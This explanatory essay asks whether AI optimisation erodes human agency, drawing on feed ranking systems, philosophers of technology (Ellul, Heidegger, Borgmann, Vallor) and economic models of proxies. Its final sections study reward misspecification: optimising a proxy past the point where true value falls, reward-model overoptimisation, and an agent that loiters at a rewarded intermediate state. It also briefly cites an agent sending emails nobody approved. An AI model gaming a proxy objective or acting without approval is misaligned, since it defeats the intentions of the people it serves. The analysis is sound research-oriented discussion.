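# Does AI-driven optimisation erode human agency? The arguments about optimisation, slowing down and stewardship

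## What do "optimisation" and "agency" mean here?

The debate is about whether software that maximises measurable goals leaves people with less say over what they do and what they live for. Some philosophers of technology argue that it does, because it crowds out the weighing of reasons by which people settle their goals. Some of these critics want societies to adopt AI more slowly. Others want humans to act as stewards, who look after something on trust and answer to others for it, and a few want both. Their opponents reply that well-designed institutions can meet the concern. Part of the disagreement is about words. "Optimisation" can mean a branch of mathematics or a whole attitude to life, and writers on AI use "agency" for two different things, one of which can increase while the other decreases.

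### An optimising system at work

To optimise is to search for the option that scores highest on a stated objective, within stated limits. *Convex Optimization*, by Boyd, Vandenberghe and Nobel, writes the standard problem as choosing $x$ to minimise $f_0(x)$, subject to constraints such as $f_i(x) \le 0$. Here $x$ is the action, $f_0$ is the objective, and the constraints rule some actions out. Maximising a score is the same as minimising its negative. In a route planner, $x$ is a route, the objective is travel time, and the constraints include one-way streets and perhaps the driver's wish to avoid tolls.

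The modern method of optimisation dates from the 1940s. Phil Tinline's *The Cult of Optimization*, in The Ideas Letter, describes how George Dantzig, a mathematician at the Pentagon, grew impatient in 1947 with commanders who relied on "experience" and "mature judgment" to choose among an astronomical number of possible plans. His simplex algorithm could find the best plan if someone first wrote down exactly what "best" meant. This made planning more honest, because a written goal is easier to challenge than a general's hunch, but anything left unwritten had no effect on the result.

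A video feed shows the difficulty better than a route planner. According to Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system* (updated June 2026), the system first gathers videos that a user might like, and a lightweight model then narrows them to between 10 and 100. Further models predict how long the user will watch each video and whether she will finish it, like it, hide it or ask for less of the same. The system combines these predictions into one score and ranks the videos by it. This score is the objective, and the constraints include "integrity" rules that limit the spread of problematic content.

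Meta's description lists the predictions without their weights. X, the social network that was once Twitter, has published some of its own, and they show how much depends on them. X's ranker adds up predicted reactions, each multiplied by a weight:

$$\text{score} = w_{\text{reply}}\,p_{\text{reply}} + w_{\text{like}}\,p_{\text{like}} + \dots$$

In the 2023 release, a reply counted 27 times as much as a like, according to documentation discussed in Bekavac and Mayer's *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026). *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) puts the reply weight of that period at 13.5, which implies a like weight of 0.5, and reports that X's published weights of August 2026 cut the reply weight to 5.0. Suppose that one invented post gets replies from 2% of viewers and likes from 10%, while another gets replies from 1% and likes from 30%. Ignoring all other reactions, the first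 post scores higher under the old weights, by 0.32 to 0.285. With the reply weight at 5.0 and the like weight unchanged, it scores lower, by 0.15 to 0.20. The ranking reverses because someone at X changed the reply weight, even though the posts and the readers are the same.

A feed is supposed to deliver something like videos worth the viewer's time, and each of these reactions is a proxy for that, a measurable stand-in for something that matters but is hard to measure. *FlexRec* (2026), a paper on recommender systems, uses the share of a video that someone watches "as a proxy for user interest". *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes how Meta asked randomly chosen viewers how well a video matched their interests. The company's earlier rules of thumb had a precision of 48.3%, meaning that fewer than half of the videos they marked as matching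 did so by the viewer's own account. A model trained on the survey answers reached 63.2%, a large improvement, which is evidence that engineers can do something about a poor proxy. But Meta still judged the new model a success partly because it raised retention, the rate at which people come back to the app, and a person may come back often to an app she would rather use less.

### Agency and autonomy

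Philipp Koralus, a philosopher who directs a laboratory on human-centred AI at Oxford, distinguished agency from autonomy in a January 2026 lecture. In the text published by the Institute for Ethics in AI, he defined agency as "being able to take effective means to your ends". Autonomy concerns whether the ends, and the judgements behind them, are one's own. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (Koralus, 2025) had earlier described autonomy as self-rule, or ownership of one's judgements about what to do and what is true. For the purposes of this debate, agency has the meaning Koralus gave it in the lecture, and autonomy is the capacity to form, examine and revise one's ends oneself.

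A single tool can raise agency and lower autonomy. Suppose a nurse wants a job with regular hours. She asks an AI assistant to find openings near her home and draft the applications, and it does in an evening what would have taken her weeks. This raises her agency without changing her autonomy. A year later she asks what she should do next with her career. The assistant suggests management, draws up a plan and books the courses, and she easily becomes a manager. If she never considered whether she wanted this, and could not now say why she does, she has become better at reaching ends that are less her own, even though nobody lied to her or took an option away. In a single episode like this, she only fails to use her capacity to decide what she wants. The worry is that hundreds of them could weaken that capacity and lead to what Koralus calls "autocomplete for life".

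Someone who refuses all such help risks the opposite loss. She may keep every judgement for herself but achieve little, especially if her competitors use AI. Koralus therefore treats the choice as a dilemma, and on his view using less AI cannot be the whole answer.

What makes an end one's own is an old dispute, and the verdict on the nurse depends on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) sorts the answers into four families:

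- On coherentist accounts, people govern themselves when their motives fit their own standpoint, such as their higher-order desires about which desires should move them. Where the standpoint came from is irrelevant.
- Reasons-responsive accounts ask whether a person's motives would respond to a wide enough range of reasons for and against what she does.
- Responsiveness-to-reasoning accounts ask whether she can test a motive against everything else she believes and wants, and change it if it fails.
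- Incompatibilists hold that nobody governs actions that outside causes fully determine.

If the nurse is happy in management, a coherentist has no objection, whatever part the assistant played. An incompatibilist does, but the objection applies equally to the influence of parents, schools and the weather, so it gives no special reason to worry about software. Critics who say that a feed or an assistant has given contented people ends that are not their own therefore need one of the two middle accounts, or something like them. The definition of autonomy as forming, examining and revising one's ends is closest to the reasoning account, though a committed coherentist will think it too demanding.

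Two other usages cause confusion. Engineers use "autonomy" to describe machines. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines it as the extent to which an AI agent is designed to operate without user involvement. A more autonomous machine may free a person to think about her goals, or may let her avoid thinking about them. Many writers also use "agency" for both ideas. For example, *Protecting and Promoting Human Agency in Education* (2026) says that AI can help pupils accomplish challenging tasks, but warns that it can also make them lose their own voice in writing. It treats both as effects on agency, though the first is about what pupils can get done and the second is about whose thoughts their essays contain.

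### Deliberation, alone and together

People exercise autonomy through deliberation. An individual deliberates by weighing the considerations for and against her possible actions in order to settle what to do. Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024), in *Practical Reason*, stress that she does this from the first-person point of view, as someone making a choice rather than an observer predicting it. A feed, like an observer, predicts what she will do. It estimates the probability that she will watch a video, but she can be likely to watch one without having good reason to.

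Philosophers disagree about whether people can reason about their ends or only about the means to them. On the first view, people can deliberate about the ends themselves, and may discover halfway through a plan that it is not worth pursuing. A system that pursues a fixed objective leaves out this kind of reasoning. On the second view, reason can only find means to ends a person already has, so a good enough optimiser could in principle take over nearly all of the deliberation once it had the ends. Most critics of optimisation take the first view, usually without arguing for it.

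For groups, Bächtiger, Dryzek and colleagues (2018), in *Deliberative Democracy*, define deliberation as communication in which people weigh and reflect on their preferences, values and interests in matters of common concern. They keep the definition minimal so that "bad deliberation" is not a contradiction. They contrast deliberation with aggregation, which normally means counting votes, and note that working democracies need both, and that talking before a vote helps people understand the issue and their own interests. Ranking by engagement is also aggregation, since it tallies reactions, but it does so without prior discussion and often without participants knowing that their reactions are counted. Bächtiger and colleagues also acknowledge that long discussion can prevent urgent action, so less deliberation is not always a loss.

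### How far AI optimisation reaches in late 2026

Feeds are the largest case. By estimates that Koralus cited in his lecture, recommender systems steer around 14 billion hours of human attention a day. Companies now use language models in these systems. Bekavac and Mayer found that X uses its model, Grok, to moderate, annotate and rank posts, and they quote Mark Zuckerberg as saying that Meta is merging language models with the systems behind Facebook and Instagram. Outsiders can check little of this, even where a company publishes code. Bekavac and Mayer counted 13 points where X's running system depends on something missing from the published code. For instance, the code marks down posts from accounts a viewer does not follow by a factor of 0.75, but the live system may use a different one.

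Lenders score applicants on their predicted chance of repaying, and employers use software to sort job applications before a person reads them. Tinline describes firms, especially in logistics, that give each employee a running score to keep them competing. He calls this "digital Taylorism", after the management consultant Frederick Taylor, who timed factory workers in the early twentieth century.

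Assistants and agents fit the definition of optimisation less neatly. Developers optimise a model during training, first to predict text and then to earn high ratings for its answers or finished tasks, but in an ordinary conversation nobody has set a number for it to maximise. Assistants and agents get their reach from the range of tasks people hand over to them. Agents now write software, handle correspondence and complete whole tasks from a short request. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the largest companies respond to AI risks, cites a warning from the software firm Salesforce that an AI might send emails which a sales manager has neither reviewed nor approved. Summerfield (2026), announcing an Oxford lecture, predicted an automated "influence economy", in which conversational systems compete to sway what people buy and how they vote. Such systems would fit the definition more closely,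 because somebody would have set a number for them to maximise.

### Four claims inside one charge

The same study of company practice puts the delegation of key decisions, the loss of a person's ability to shape a fulfilling life and the weakening of her mind into one category of risk. Critics of optimisation often do likewise. Their charge contains at least four claims, and each can be true while the others are false:

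1. The objective misses what matters.
2. People adopt the objective as their own.
3. People stop exercising judgement.
4. Institutions stop needing human judgement.

The claim that an objective misses what matters is about the system, and Meta's survey shows that it can be tested. In an extract from their book *System Error*, published by Time in 2021, the Stanford academics Rob Reich, Mehran Sahami and Jeremy Weinstein describe two ways this can happen. A company may choose a bad proxy, as Facebook did when it used growth in users to measure whether it was bringing the world together. Or it may hit its target but do damage elsewhere. Farmers, for example, have cut the time it takes to raise a chicken from 55 days to 35, but this has harmed the climate and public health. The remedy in both cases is to correct the objective or add constraints, and sometimes to let users make some of the corrections.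 *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta that shows people a list of their inferred interests in plain words and lets them add or suppress entries. Later inferences cannot overrule these changes. Users judged about 88.5% of the displayed interests accurate. However, they can control only topics, and the existing rankers stay in place. Where no measure is adequate, the remedy is to keep the decision away from the optimiser.

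Even a good objective can become a problem when people adopt it as their own. For example, a man buys a step counter for his health, and a year later he is pacing the kitchen at eleven at night on a sore knee to reach 10,000 steps. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls this value capture. A more accurate proxy for health would not obviously help the man, and he might find it more tempting. A display he can turn off, or a target he has set and can change, would give him the distance he needs from the number.

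A route planner can weaken a driver's judgement even when nothing else is wrong. Minimising travel time is close to what most drivers want, and few come to value speed for its own sake, but a driver who has followed the planner's directions for ten years may be unable to cross her own city without them. That hardly matters for routes, but Koralus is concerned that the same could happen to judgements about how to live. If it does, the remedy is practice, along with tools designed to prompt users with questions as well as give them answers.

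Finally, a bank's loan officers might judge as well as they ever did, but nobody consults them because an automated score is cheaper. Training the officers would not change this. Writers on gradual disempowerment expect this pattern to spread through the economy and the state. If they are right, the remedy has to be collective, such as a legal right to a human decision or an office with the power to overrule the system.

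The two main proposals, slower adoption and stewardship, help with some of these harms more than others. Slower adoption gives people time to notice all of them, and it matters most where a change would be hard to undo, but it does not fix a badly chosen objective. Stewardship best addresses the problem of institutions that no longer need human judgement, since it keeps someone in post who must answer for the result. But it depends on that person's judgement still being sound, so it will fail if people have already stopped exercising theirs.

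## Why have philosophers of technology feared that efficiency displaces human ends?

Philosophers raised this fear long before video feeds or AI assistants existed. Lewis Mumford, an American critic of technology born in 1895, thought that modern societies had come to value efficiency for itself rather than for what it served, as McGlynn recounts in *AI and the Myth of the Machine* (2026). Four other writers developed this suspicion into step-by-step arguments, but they disagree about the cause. Jacques Ellul blamed competition between methods, Martin Heidegger blamed a way of seeing the world, Albert Borgmann blamed the devices in people's homes, and Shannon Vallor blames the way people talk about AI.

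### Ellul: the best method leaves nothing to choose

Ellul taught law at Bordeaux and had been a leader in the French Resistance. Ellul (1954), in *The Technological Society*, used the word "technique" for "the totality of methods rationally arrived at and having absolute efficiency" in every field of human activity. Machines are only part of it. Propaganda is a technique in his sense, and so are office organisation and methods of teaching. His argument goes roughly like this:

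1. In any field, people can measure methods by their results, and at a given time one method comes out best.
2. Once they have measured, they have nothing left to choose, just as nobody chooses whether 4 is greater than 3.
3. Anyone who keeps to a worse method, out of tradition or scruple, loses to those who adopt the better one.
4. Techniques combine with one another and cause problems that only further techniques can solve, so they keep multiplying.
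5. Therefore the most efficient method takes over one field after another, and people merely register results where they used to decide.

Ellul's third step is a dilemma. A person can keep her freedom of choice and suffer defeat, or accept the technical method and win "by submitting irreparably to technical slavery". In Ellul's view, people could once avoid this choice. A Roman who disliked the Empire could go and live as a hermit, and the state could do little about it. Ellul illustrates the fourth step with the kitchen waste-disposal unit, which saves housework but pollutes the rivers, so that engineers then need a way to put oxygen back into the water. The American sociologist Robert Merton, in his foreword to the English translation, summed up the result as a search for "continually improved means to carelessly examined ends".

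The second step in this argument is the weak one. Efficiency is the ratio of what we get out to what we put in, and somebody has to decide what counts as each. Andrew Feenberg, a philosopher in the tradition of critical theory, built his reply to writers like Ellul on this point. *Questioning Technology* (1999) uses the example of American steamboat boilers, which killed or injured thousands of people in the first half of the nineteenth century. Safer boilers cost more, shipowners resisted them, and Congress did not impose strict rules until 1852. After that, engineers looked for the most efficient boiler that met the rules, and later generations saw the thicker walls as just part of what a boiler is. Feenberg concludes that several designs will usually work, that the choice among them reflects who had a say, and that a wider group of people could have chosen differently.

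Some of Ellul's own examples support Feenberg. He mentions firms that gave up their highest rate of output for a steadier one, which he calls only an improvement of the method. But somebody had to decide that steadiness was worth more than volume, much as somebody at X decided that a reply should count for less. Ellul also reports that buyers acquired England's largest glass factory in 1933 and destroyed it. He took this as a sign that capitalism was holding technique back, and predicted that technique would crush capitalism as a result. Seventy years later, capitalism has outlasted the Soviet system, whose theorists boasted of giving technical progress free play.

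The third step holds up better. A shipowner who fitted expensive boilers when his rivals did not might well have lost his trade to them. The law worked because it bound all shipowners at once. So Feenberg is right that designs can be different, and Ellul is right that a person or firm acting alone often cannot afford to change them. A bank that keeps its loan officers after its competitors have switched to automated scores could lose business in the same way as the shipowner.

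Critics have often called Ellul a fatalist. The New Atlantis' *Confronting the Technological Society* concedes that his prose sometimes sinks into "angsty fatalism" and partly attributes this to the early 1950s, when the war had just ended and the arms race was under way. Ellul denied the charge. He said that he was forecasting a probability, and that the forecast would prove wrong if enough people saw the threat and asserted their freedom. When asked how they should do this, he replied that he did "not yet know."

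### Heidegger: the river as a water-power supplier

Ellul thought the trouble lay in how people select methods, but Heidegger's *The Question Concerning Technology* (1954) traces it to how things appear to people before they select anything. Heidegger calls every technology a way of "revealing", meaning that it leads people to see things as being of a certain sort. The old wooden bridge over the Rhine joined the two banks and left the river a river, whereas the hydroelectric plant turns it into a supplier of water pressure. He argues that even as part of the landscape, the Rhine is now an attraction on call for tour groups.

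Heidegger used the term "standing-reserve" for things that people see as stock to be ordered up when needed. He called this outlook *Ge-stell*, which English translators render as "Enframing".

He then applies this premise to people, who become part of the stock even though they do the ordering. The forester who walks his grandfather's path to measure felled timber now works to meet the paper industry's demand for cellulose, whether he knows it or not. Heidegger also noted the new talk of "human resources" and of the supply of patients for a clinic. His last premise is that this outlook "drives out every other possibility of revealing", including the knowledge that it is only one outlook among several. He concludes that the chief danger of technology, greater than that of lethal machines, is that people will come to see themselves as stock and be unable to see anything differently. This would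 be a loss of autonomy more than of agency. A manager who sees her staff only as capacity may be very effective, but she cannot examine her ends because she has no other way of looking at them.

Heidegger qualified this claim. He wrote that people never become mere stock, because they take part in the ordering, and that Enframing is "never a fate that compels". But he also held that human action could not counter the danger directly. He recommended reflection and placed some hope in art. In *Heidegger on Technology's Danger and Promise in the Age of AI*, Thomson (2025) applies this thinking to generative AI and other new technologies, and says that people will see what is important about them only if they step back, at least briefly, from the demand to act at once. Hans Jonas, who had studied under Heidegger, gave people a more active role in his ethics of responsibility for the future.

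Peter-Paul Verbeek, a Dutch philosopher, thinks no single outlook can explain a dam, a clinic and a sawmill. He belongs to a movement that asked philosophers to study particular technologies instead of theorising about "technology" as a whole. In *What Things Do* (2005), he argues that Heidegger traces technology back to the outlook that makes it possible, and so never looks at what a given object does to the people who use it. One of his examples, in *Moralizing Technology* (2011), is the ultrasound scan in pregnancy. The scan presents the fetus as a possible patient, separate from its mother, and makes the parents responsible for deciding what to do about the findings. Neither change amounts to treating anyone as stock, and a dam causes neither, so someone who began from "technology" in general would have missed both.

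Heidegger's examples also don't fully support his argument. He contrasts the power station with the old windmill, which did not store energy. But medieval millers dammed streams and kept the water in ponds until they wanted to grind, so people were holding rivers in reserve centuries before modern physics. His account of the forester mentions "profit-making in the lumber industry", which is a fact about who owns the forest and what they want from it. A village that owned the same forest could use the same saws and fell fewer trees. Plunkett (2024) restates the critique but cautiously puts "purportedly" before "totalizing character". Without the totalizing part, the critique is a smaller claim that one can check case by case. It fits a warehouse that gives each worker a running score, or a feed that treats its viewers as a supply of watching time, better than it fits a hospital scanner.

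### Borgmann: what central heating took away

Borgmann, an American philosopher, did look at particular objects. His best-known case is the heating of a house in Montana a century before he wrote. The father cut the wood, the mother lit the stove each morning and the children kept the firebox full. Borgmann (1984), in *The Difference Between Things and Devices*, observes that such a stove gave the family more than warmth. They gathered around it, the work it required gave each of them a place in the household, and they learned skills from one another. Central heating supplies only warmth. It does so instantly, safely and effortlessly in every room, from hidden machinery.

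He calls the warmth the "commodity", meaning what the device is there for, and he argues that the pattern is general:

1. Some practices provide several goods at once, and some of those goods, such as skill and company, come from the effort that the practice demands.
2. A device provides one of the goods, and engineers improve it by making it demand less.
3. A device that replaces a practice therefore takes the other goods away, however well it works.
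4. People compare the two by the commodity alone and regard the rest as a burden, so they notice the gain and overlook the loss.
5. As devices spread, then, people have more commodities and fewer of the practices that gave those commodities meaning, and at no point do they decide that they want this.

Borgmann's evidence for the third and fourth steps comes partly from George Sturt, the last of a family of English wheelwrights. Sturt's men shaped each cart to the soil and hills of the farm that would use it, often to a sixteenth of an inch. When machines came into the shop, wages rose, and the work became "less interesting to the workman, although far more sure in its results". Inspecting the carts would not reveal what the men lost. One memoir by a man who missed the old shop is weak evidence for a general law about devices, but it does show that output can improve while the practice gets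 worse.

Borgmann considers whether schools could stop people feeling cut off from their devices by teaching them how the devices work, and argues that this knowledge would remain theoretical. Nobody can repair a microchip by hand, and a furnace's owner learns nothing from it about the people who made it or the place they live in. In 1984 he also remarked that "friendly" computers showed how far apart the function and the machinery had moved, since everyone could use the function and almost nobody understood the machinery. An assistant that answers in ordinary English widens that gap.

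Suppose a man asks an assistant to write a letter of condolence to a friend's widow. He gets a good letter, possibly a better one than he would have written. But he loses the hour he would have spent remembering his friend, and a better assistant will not change that.

Borgmann's third step is easier to defend than his conclusion. He admits that people often found the old tasks burdensome, and a family that no longer cuts wood has hours to spend on something else. The furnace doesn't determine whether they take up music or watch television. The second step has exceptions too. Christianity Today's *Wow Sweet* (2004) accepts that his account fits furnaces and light bulbs, but points to expensive kitchen ranges and cars as devices that people gather round and talk about. Verbeek similarly argues that designers can make products that invite people to take part. *Disrupting the Device Paradigm*,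 a 2015 design paper, likewise reads Borgmann as describing how *some* technologies are designed. An assistant could begin by asking the man what he remembers about his friend. But companies may have little reason to build it that way if customers prefer the quick letter, which would make Ellul's third step relevant again.

Borgmann's later article, *The Moral Complexion of Consumption*, recommends accepting devices in some areas of life and making room in others for what he called focal practices, which take effort and hold a person's attention. This is a mild remedy that lets people keep their furnaces, and individuals can try it without new legislation.

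### Vallor: the measure in the word "superhuman"

Vallor, who directs a centre for the ethics of technology at Edinburgh, draws on Borgmann but starts from the word "superhuman". At a machine-learning conference in September 2023, she asked Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, why he kept using it to describe AI. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, Vallor (2024) uses the exchange to argue that to be superhuman is to have the powers of a human being and more besides. Superman qualifies because he loves, grieves and doubts as people do, only more intensely. Nobody calls an aeroplane or a cheetah superhuman, though both are faster than any runner.

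Bengio applied the word "superhuman" to systems that would beat people at a "vast array of tasks", and OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Vallor argues that these descriptions make sense only if a human being is a versatile machine for completing tasks. People who accept that picture will judge themselves and one another by speed and accuracy, and will increasingly lose to AI by those measures. She concludes that talk of superhuman AI devalues human agency and autonomy, whether the speaker is selling AI or warning against it.

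Her book *The AI Mirror* (2024) makes the same case at length. Models trained on records of what people have done reflect only part of human life. If people come to know themselves mainly through such systems, she writes in a passage quoted in Comment's *Seeing AI Seeing Ourselves*, "whatever they miss will sink further into invisibility". According to Stanford Social Innovation Review's *The AI Mirror*, she expects people to hear repeatedly that they are "slower, weaker, less reliable" than AI. As a result, she writes in another passage Comment quotes, societies use AI in ways that "disable the humane virtues by treating them as unnecessary" for running things efficiently.

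It is doubtful that calling AI "superhuman" implies a lower view of humanity. One can say that a program is superhuman at chess without thinking any less of people who play chess, and plenty of people still play it. Bengio's warnings also rely only on the narrow sense of the word, because a system could do great harm to a power grid without feeling anything. Vallor agrees with him about many of the dangers and says that he could describe them without the word. She needs evidence that people who hear such talk start to measure themselves by it. She mentions that young Americans' love of reading is at its lowest in decades, but this could have many causes, and she herself blames an education system, older than the talk about AI, that trains children to produce test answers.

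Vallor is more hopeful than Ellul or Heidegger. She takes from Borgmann the observations that cooking gained prestige after the microwave arrived and that treadmills did not stop people from running outdoors. These cases are evidence that displaced practices aren't always lost for good, but they may not show that everyone regains them. *Seeing AI Seeing Ourselves* suggests that human teachers, coaches and carers may become available only to people who can pay extra.

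She also welcomes AI for cleaning up the environment, repairing infrastructure, modelling the climate and filling in tax forms. Her rule is to hand over the tasks that drain the energy people need for everything else. Borgmann's example of the stove shows why that rule is hard to apply. In Montana, splitting logs would have been near the top of a household's list of tasks to hand over, but on his account it helped hold the household together.

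### Can a machine ask whether it should be optimising?

*The Metaphysics We Train* (Shakeri, 2026) applies Heidegger's argument to the mathematics of machine learning. It begins with the loss, the quantity that training reduces. A common choice is the squared error, the average of $(y - f(x))^2$, where $y$ is the true value and $f(x)$ is the model's prediction. The prediction that minimises it is the mean. If half of a group of similar patients recover in 2 days and half in 10, the best prediction is 6 days, although none of them takes 6 days. Shakeri compares this to Heidegger's claim that public opinion flattens everyone towards the average.

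Shakeri acknowledges that engineers have answers. A model can predict both recovery times with a probability for each, and engineers can add a fairness requirement such as $d(G_1, G_2) \le \epsilon$, which keeps the disparity $d$ between two groups at or below a limit $\epsilon$. He thinks this only improves the calculation and leaves open whether calculating is the right approach to justice. That is a fair question to put to a designer, but no technical advance could count against his view, which is a drawback if it is a theory about machine learning. He describes his paper as an interpretation, which fits this, though he also says that part of it is "genuinely explanatory".

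Human beings know that they will die, so their choices matter to them. Heidegger calls this concern Care. Shakeri argues that an AI system does not die and has no Care, so it cannot stop and ask whether it should be optimising at all. His examples are a medical triage program that cuts costs by refusing expensive patients, a policing system that maximises arrests and keeps sending officers to the same neighbourhoods, and a feed that promotes outrage because outrage gets clicks.

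All three are systems with one fixed score, and the claim is true of them, as it is of a thermostat. They never question their aim because their designers gave them no means of representing any other, and explaining this does not require a theory of mortality.

Current language models can challenge the objectives they are given. If a hospital manager asks one for a triage rule that minimises spending, it can point out that the rule would turn away the sickest patients, propose a different aim, or decline to write the rule. It can also argue that a hospital should not decide some of these cases by score at all. Shakeri says that even the most advanced AI cannot challenge its objectives or recognise when a problem should not become an optimisation problem, which is no longer correct as a claim about what such systems can do.

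He could reply that the assistant's objection only reflects the preferences of the human raters whose favoured answers were rewarded in training, though few people would dismiss a nurse's scruples because she learned them from her parents and teachers. His stronger reply is that the developer decides which requests the model will question, and could train the next version to question fewer. A model may criticise the objective it was trained on, but the criticism does not change the training. So the assistant can ask whether to optimise, while a company or a hospital board keeps the power to act on the answer.

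The second reply is that the model feels nothing when it objects. Shakeri imagines a middle manager who schedules her staff by algorithm and senses that something is deeply wrong. He says the model has no such unease, and nothing in its answers could settle whether he is right. But he admits that people and institutions are often just as trapped in their metrics, and that humans differ only in being able, in principle, to feel the tension. This is a large concession, because if the manager feels uneasy but publishes the schedule anyway, her staff are no better off than if she had felt nothing. A model's objection helps them if it leads her to change the schedule.

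### What machines cannot do and what people stop doing

Claims about what AI cannot do call for caution, because some earlier ones proved wrong. Hubert Dreyfus, the American philosopher who first used Heidegger's ideas to criticise AI, argued that programs following rules could not grasp which facts were relevant in a situation, and he doubted that computers would beat chess champions. Shakeri grants that Dreyfus was partly wrong about the engineering. But he argues that image generators draw trousers with three legs because they inhabit no world in which trousers matter, and that more data or larger models cannot in principle fix this. Current image generators make such mistakes far less often. Vallor's essay calls ChatGPT a mindless "remixer" of culture, which describes today's AI agents poorly. AI's growing skill does not refute her claim that it is "dark inside", without consciousness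 or feeling, because skill at tasks does not show whether something has feelings.

Progress in AI has weakened the case that machines will fail at human work. The three main arguments do not depend on that case, and they become more pressing as AI improves. Borgmann assumes only that people stop doing something when a device does it for them, and a more capable device can replace more practices. Ellul assumes only that those who decline the better method lose, and the better the method, the more they lose. Vallor worries that people will measure themselves by task performance, and this worry grows as AI outperforms them at more tasks.

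This affects how one should defend human judgement. A hospital that keeps doctors in charge of triage because software makes mistakes will need another reason once the software improves. Shakeri proposes that only someone who can suffer the consequences should take an irreversible decision, but the official who approves a triage list seldom suffers from it, so his principle seems to favour the patient more than the doctor. Borgmann's reason is that the value of some activities lies in doing them rather than in their results. This applies to the condolence letter, and perhaps to a doctor's conversation with a dying patient, but not to everything that people used to do for themselves. Few people, for example, want to go back to doing long division by hand.

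## Can what people value be written down as a goal to maximise?

An engineer might answer Borgmann that his stove example describes an incomplete goal. If a family values skill and company as well as warmth, designers could write all three into the goal and let a system pursue them together. This would work if people could list what they value and weigh the items against one another. If they can't, designers need to know how much harm an incomplete goal does and whether anything can limit it.

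### When a measure becomes a target

By 1975, central bankers had found stable relationships between the money supply and the rest of the economy, and they hoped to steer the economy by controlling the money supply. That year the British economist Charles Goodhart warned them that such relationships tend to collapse once a government relies on them for control. *Culture in the Code* (Schmer-Galunder, 2026), a study that uses ideas from anthropology to examine assumptions in AI, gives Goodhart's law in its usual short form: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

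In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four of the failures known as Goodhart's law, which exam marks can illustrate. First, the pupil with the top mark was probably lucky as well as able, so choosing pupils by their marks partly means choosing luck. Second, marks may reflect understanding among ordinary pupils but not in one who drills past papers all night. Third, pupils with many books at home may get high marks, but handing out books need not raise anyone's marks. The fourth failure is the only one that involves gaming the system, as when a pupil who knows the marking scheme writes for the examiner.

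In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modelled a related problem, in which an employer wants two kinds of work but can measure only one. The more effort a worker puts into one kind, the harder she finds the other. On a flat wage she may be willing to divide her effort as the employer wishes. A bonus for the measured work draws effort away from the unmeasured work, and a larger bonus draws away more. If the unmeasured work matters enough, the employer does best to pay no bonus. This result depends on the two kinds of work competing for the worker's effort. If lessons that prepared pupils for a test also made them curious, paying teachers a bonus for test results would improve both.

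*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) points out that the designer of an AI system faces much the same problem as this employer, with a reward function in place of the pay scheme.

Holmström and Milgrom discussed teachers as an example. Suppose a teacher divides 10 hours between tested skills, which get $t$ hours, and curiosity, which gets $c$. The true value of her teaching is $\sqrt{t} + \sqrt{c}$, but the test score is only $\sqrt{t}$. The square roots reflect that the first hour spent on either achieves more than the tenth.

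| Hours on tested skills | Hours on curiosity | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 1.41 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.83 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

Moving from 2 hours to 5 raises both the score and the value. After that, the score keeps rising while the value falls. The tenth hour, for example, adds 0.16 to the score but lowers the value by 0.84. A head teacher who sees only the score will see steady improvement. Worse, if she first tries the target cautiously and checks the results in depth, she will find that the score and the value rose together, and may conclude that it is safe to push the score further.

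The same curve has appeared in AI training. In 2022, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used one large model in place of human judges, trained smaller models to predict its ratings, and then optimised answers to score highly with the smaller models. The large model's ratings of those answers rose and then fell, while the smaller models' ratings kept rising.

### How much damage can an incomplete goal do?

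In the classroom the damage has a limit, because the teacher cannot spend less than no time on curiosity. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a general theorem about what happens when the neglected thing can fall much further. They imagine a person who cares about $L$ features of the world and a robot whose objective mentions only some of them. The theorem rests on these assumptions:

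- The person's utility $U(s)$, her valuation of a state of the world $s$, is continuous and rises with every feature.
- The features compete for resources. Only states with $C(s) \le 0$ are possible, and $C$ is continuous and also rises with every feature.
- The robot's objective rises with each feature it mentions, and the robot pushes it towards the highest attainable level.
- For every utility level $u$, the possible states that are at least as good as $u$ form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Loosely, if anyone pushes the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or bad.

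However low a level of utility we choose, the robot will eventually bring the person down to that level or below it, provided at least one omitted feature can fall far enough. Of all the states the person would find acceptable, one scores best on the robot's objective. The robot can always beat that score by taking a little more from an omitted feature and using what this frees to increase a mentioned one. The highest score therefore lies outside the acceptable states. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proved the converse, that the guarantee fails without compactness.

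The theorem concerns the long run and doesn't specify when the damage begins. The school that moves from 2 hours to 5 is better off for having a target. Many real features, like curiosity, also cannot fall below a minimum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a recommender system whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The four compete because the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. If the designers optimise only revenue and engagement, each of those reaches about 7.1 and the other two fall to zero, for a total of 14.1. Five of each would have given 20, so the loss is serious but finite.

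So the theorem supports the conclusion that pursuing a fixed and incomplete goal without limit is harmful when the things the goal leaves out can decline a lot. This is narrower than the claim that metrics are harmful.

In the classroom example, a rough goal works well. Suppose the school finds a crude way to assess curiosity and gives it only half the weight it deserves. The teacher then spends 8 hours on tested skills and 2 on curiosity, and the value is 4.24, which is 0.23 below the best possible. If the school leaves curiosity out altogether, the value is 1.31 below the best possible.

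*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a case where a slight error in the objective ruins the result. A system can collect a large reward by reaching a goal, but must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. On the way, it passes through a stage that is useful only as a means to the goal. Suppose the goal gives a reward of 100, each round takes 1,000 steps, and the designers mistakenly give the intermediate stage a reward of 5 per step. Pursuing the goal yields about 0.1 per step, while waiting at the intermediate stage yields 5, so the best policy is to wait there for ever. Someone saving for a house could make the same mistake if they came to enjoy the growing balance for its own sake. Designers therefore cannot assume that an objective will give good results because it is nearly correct.

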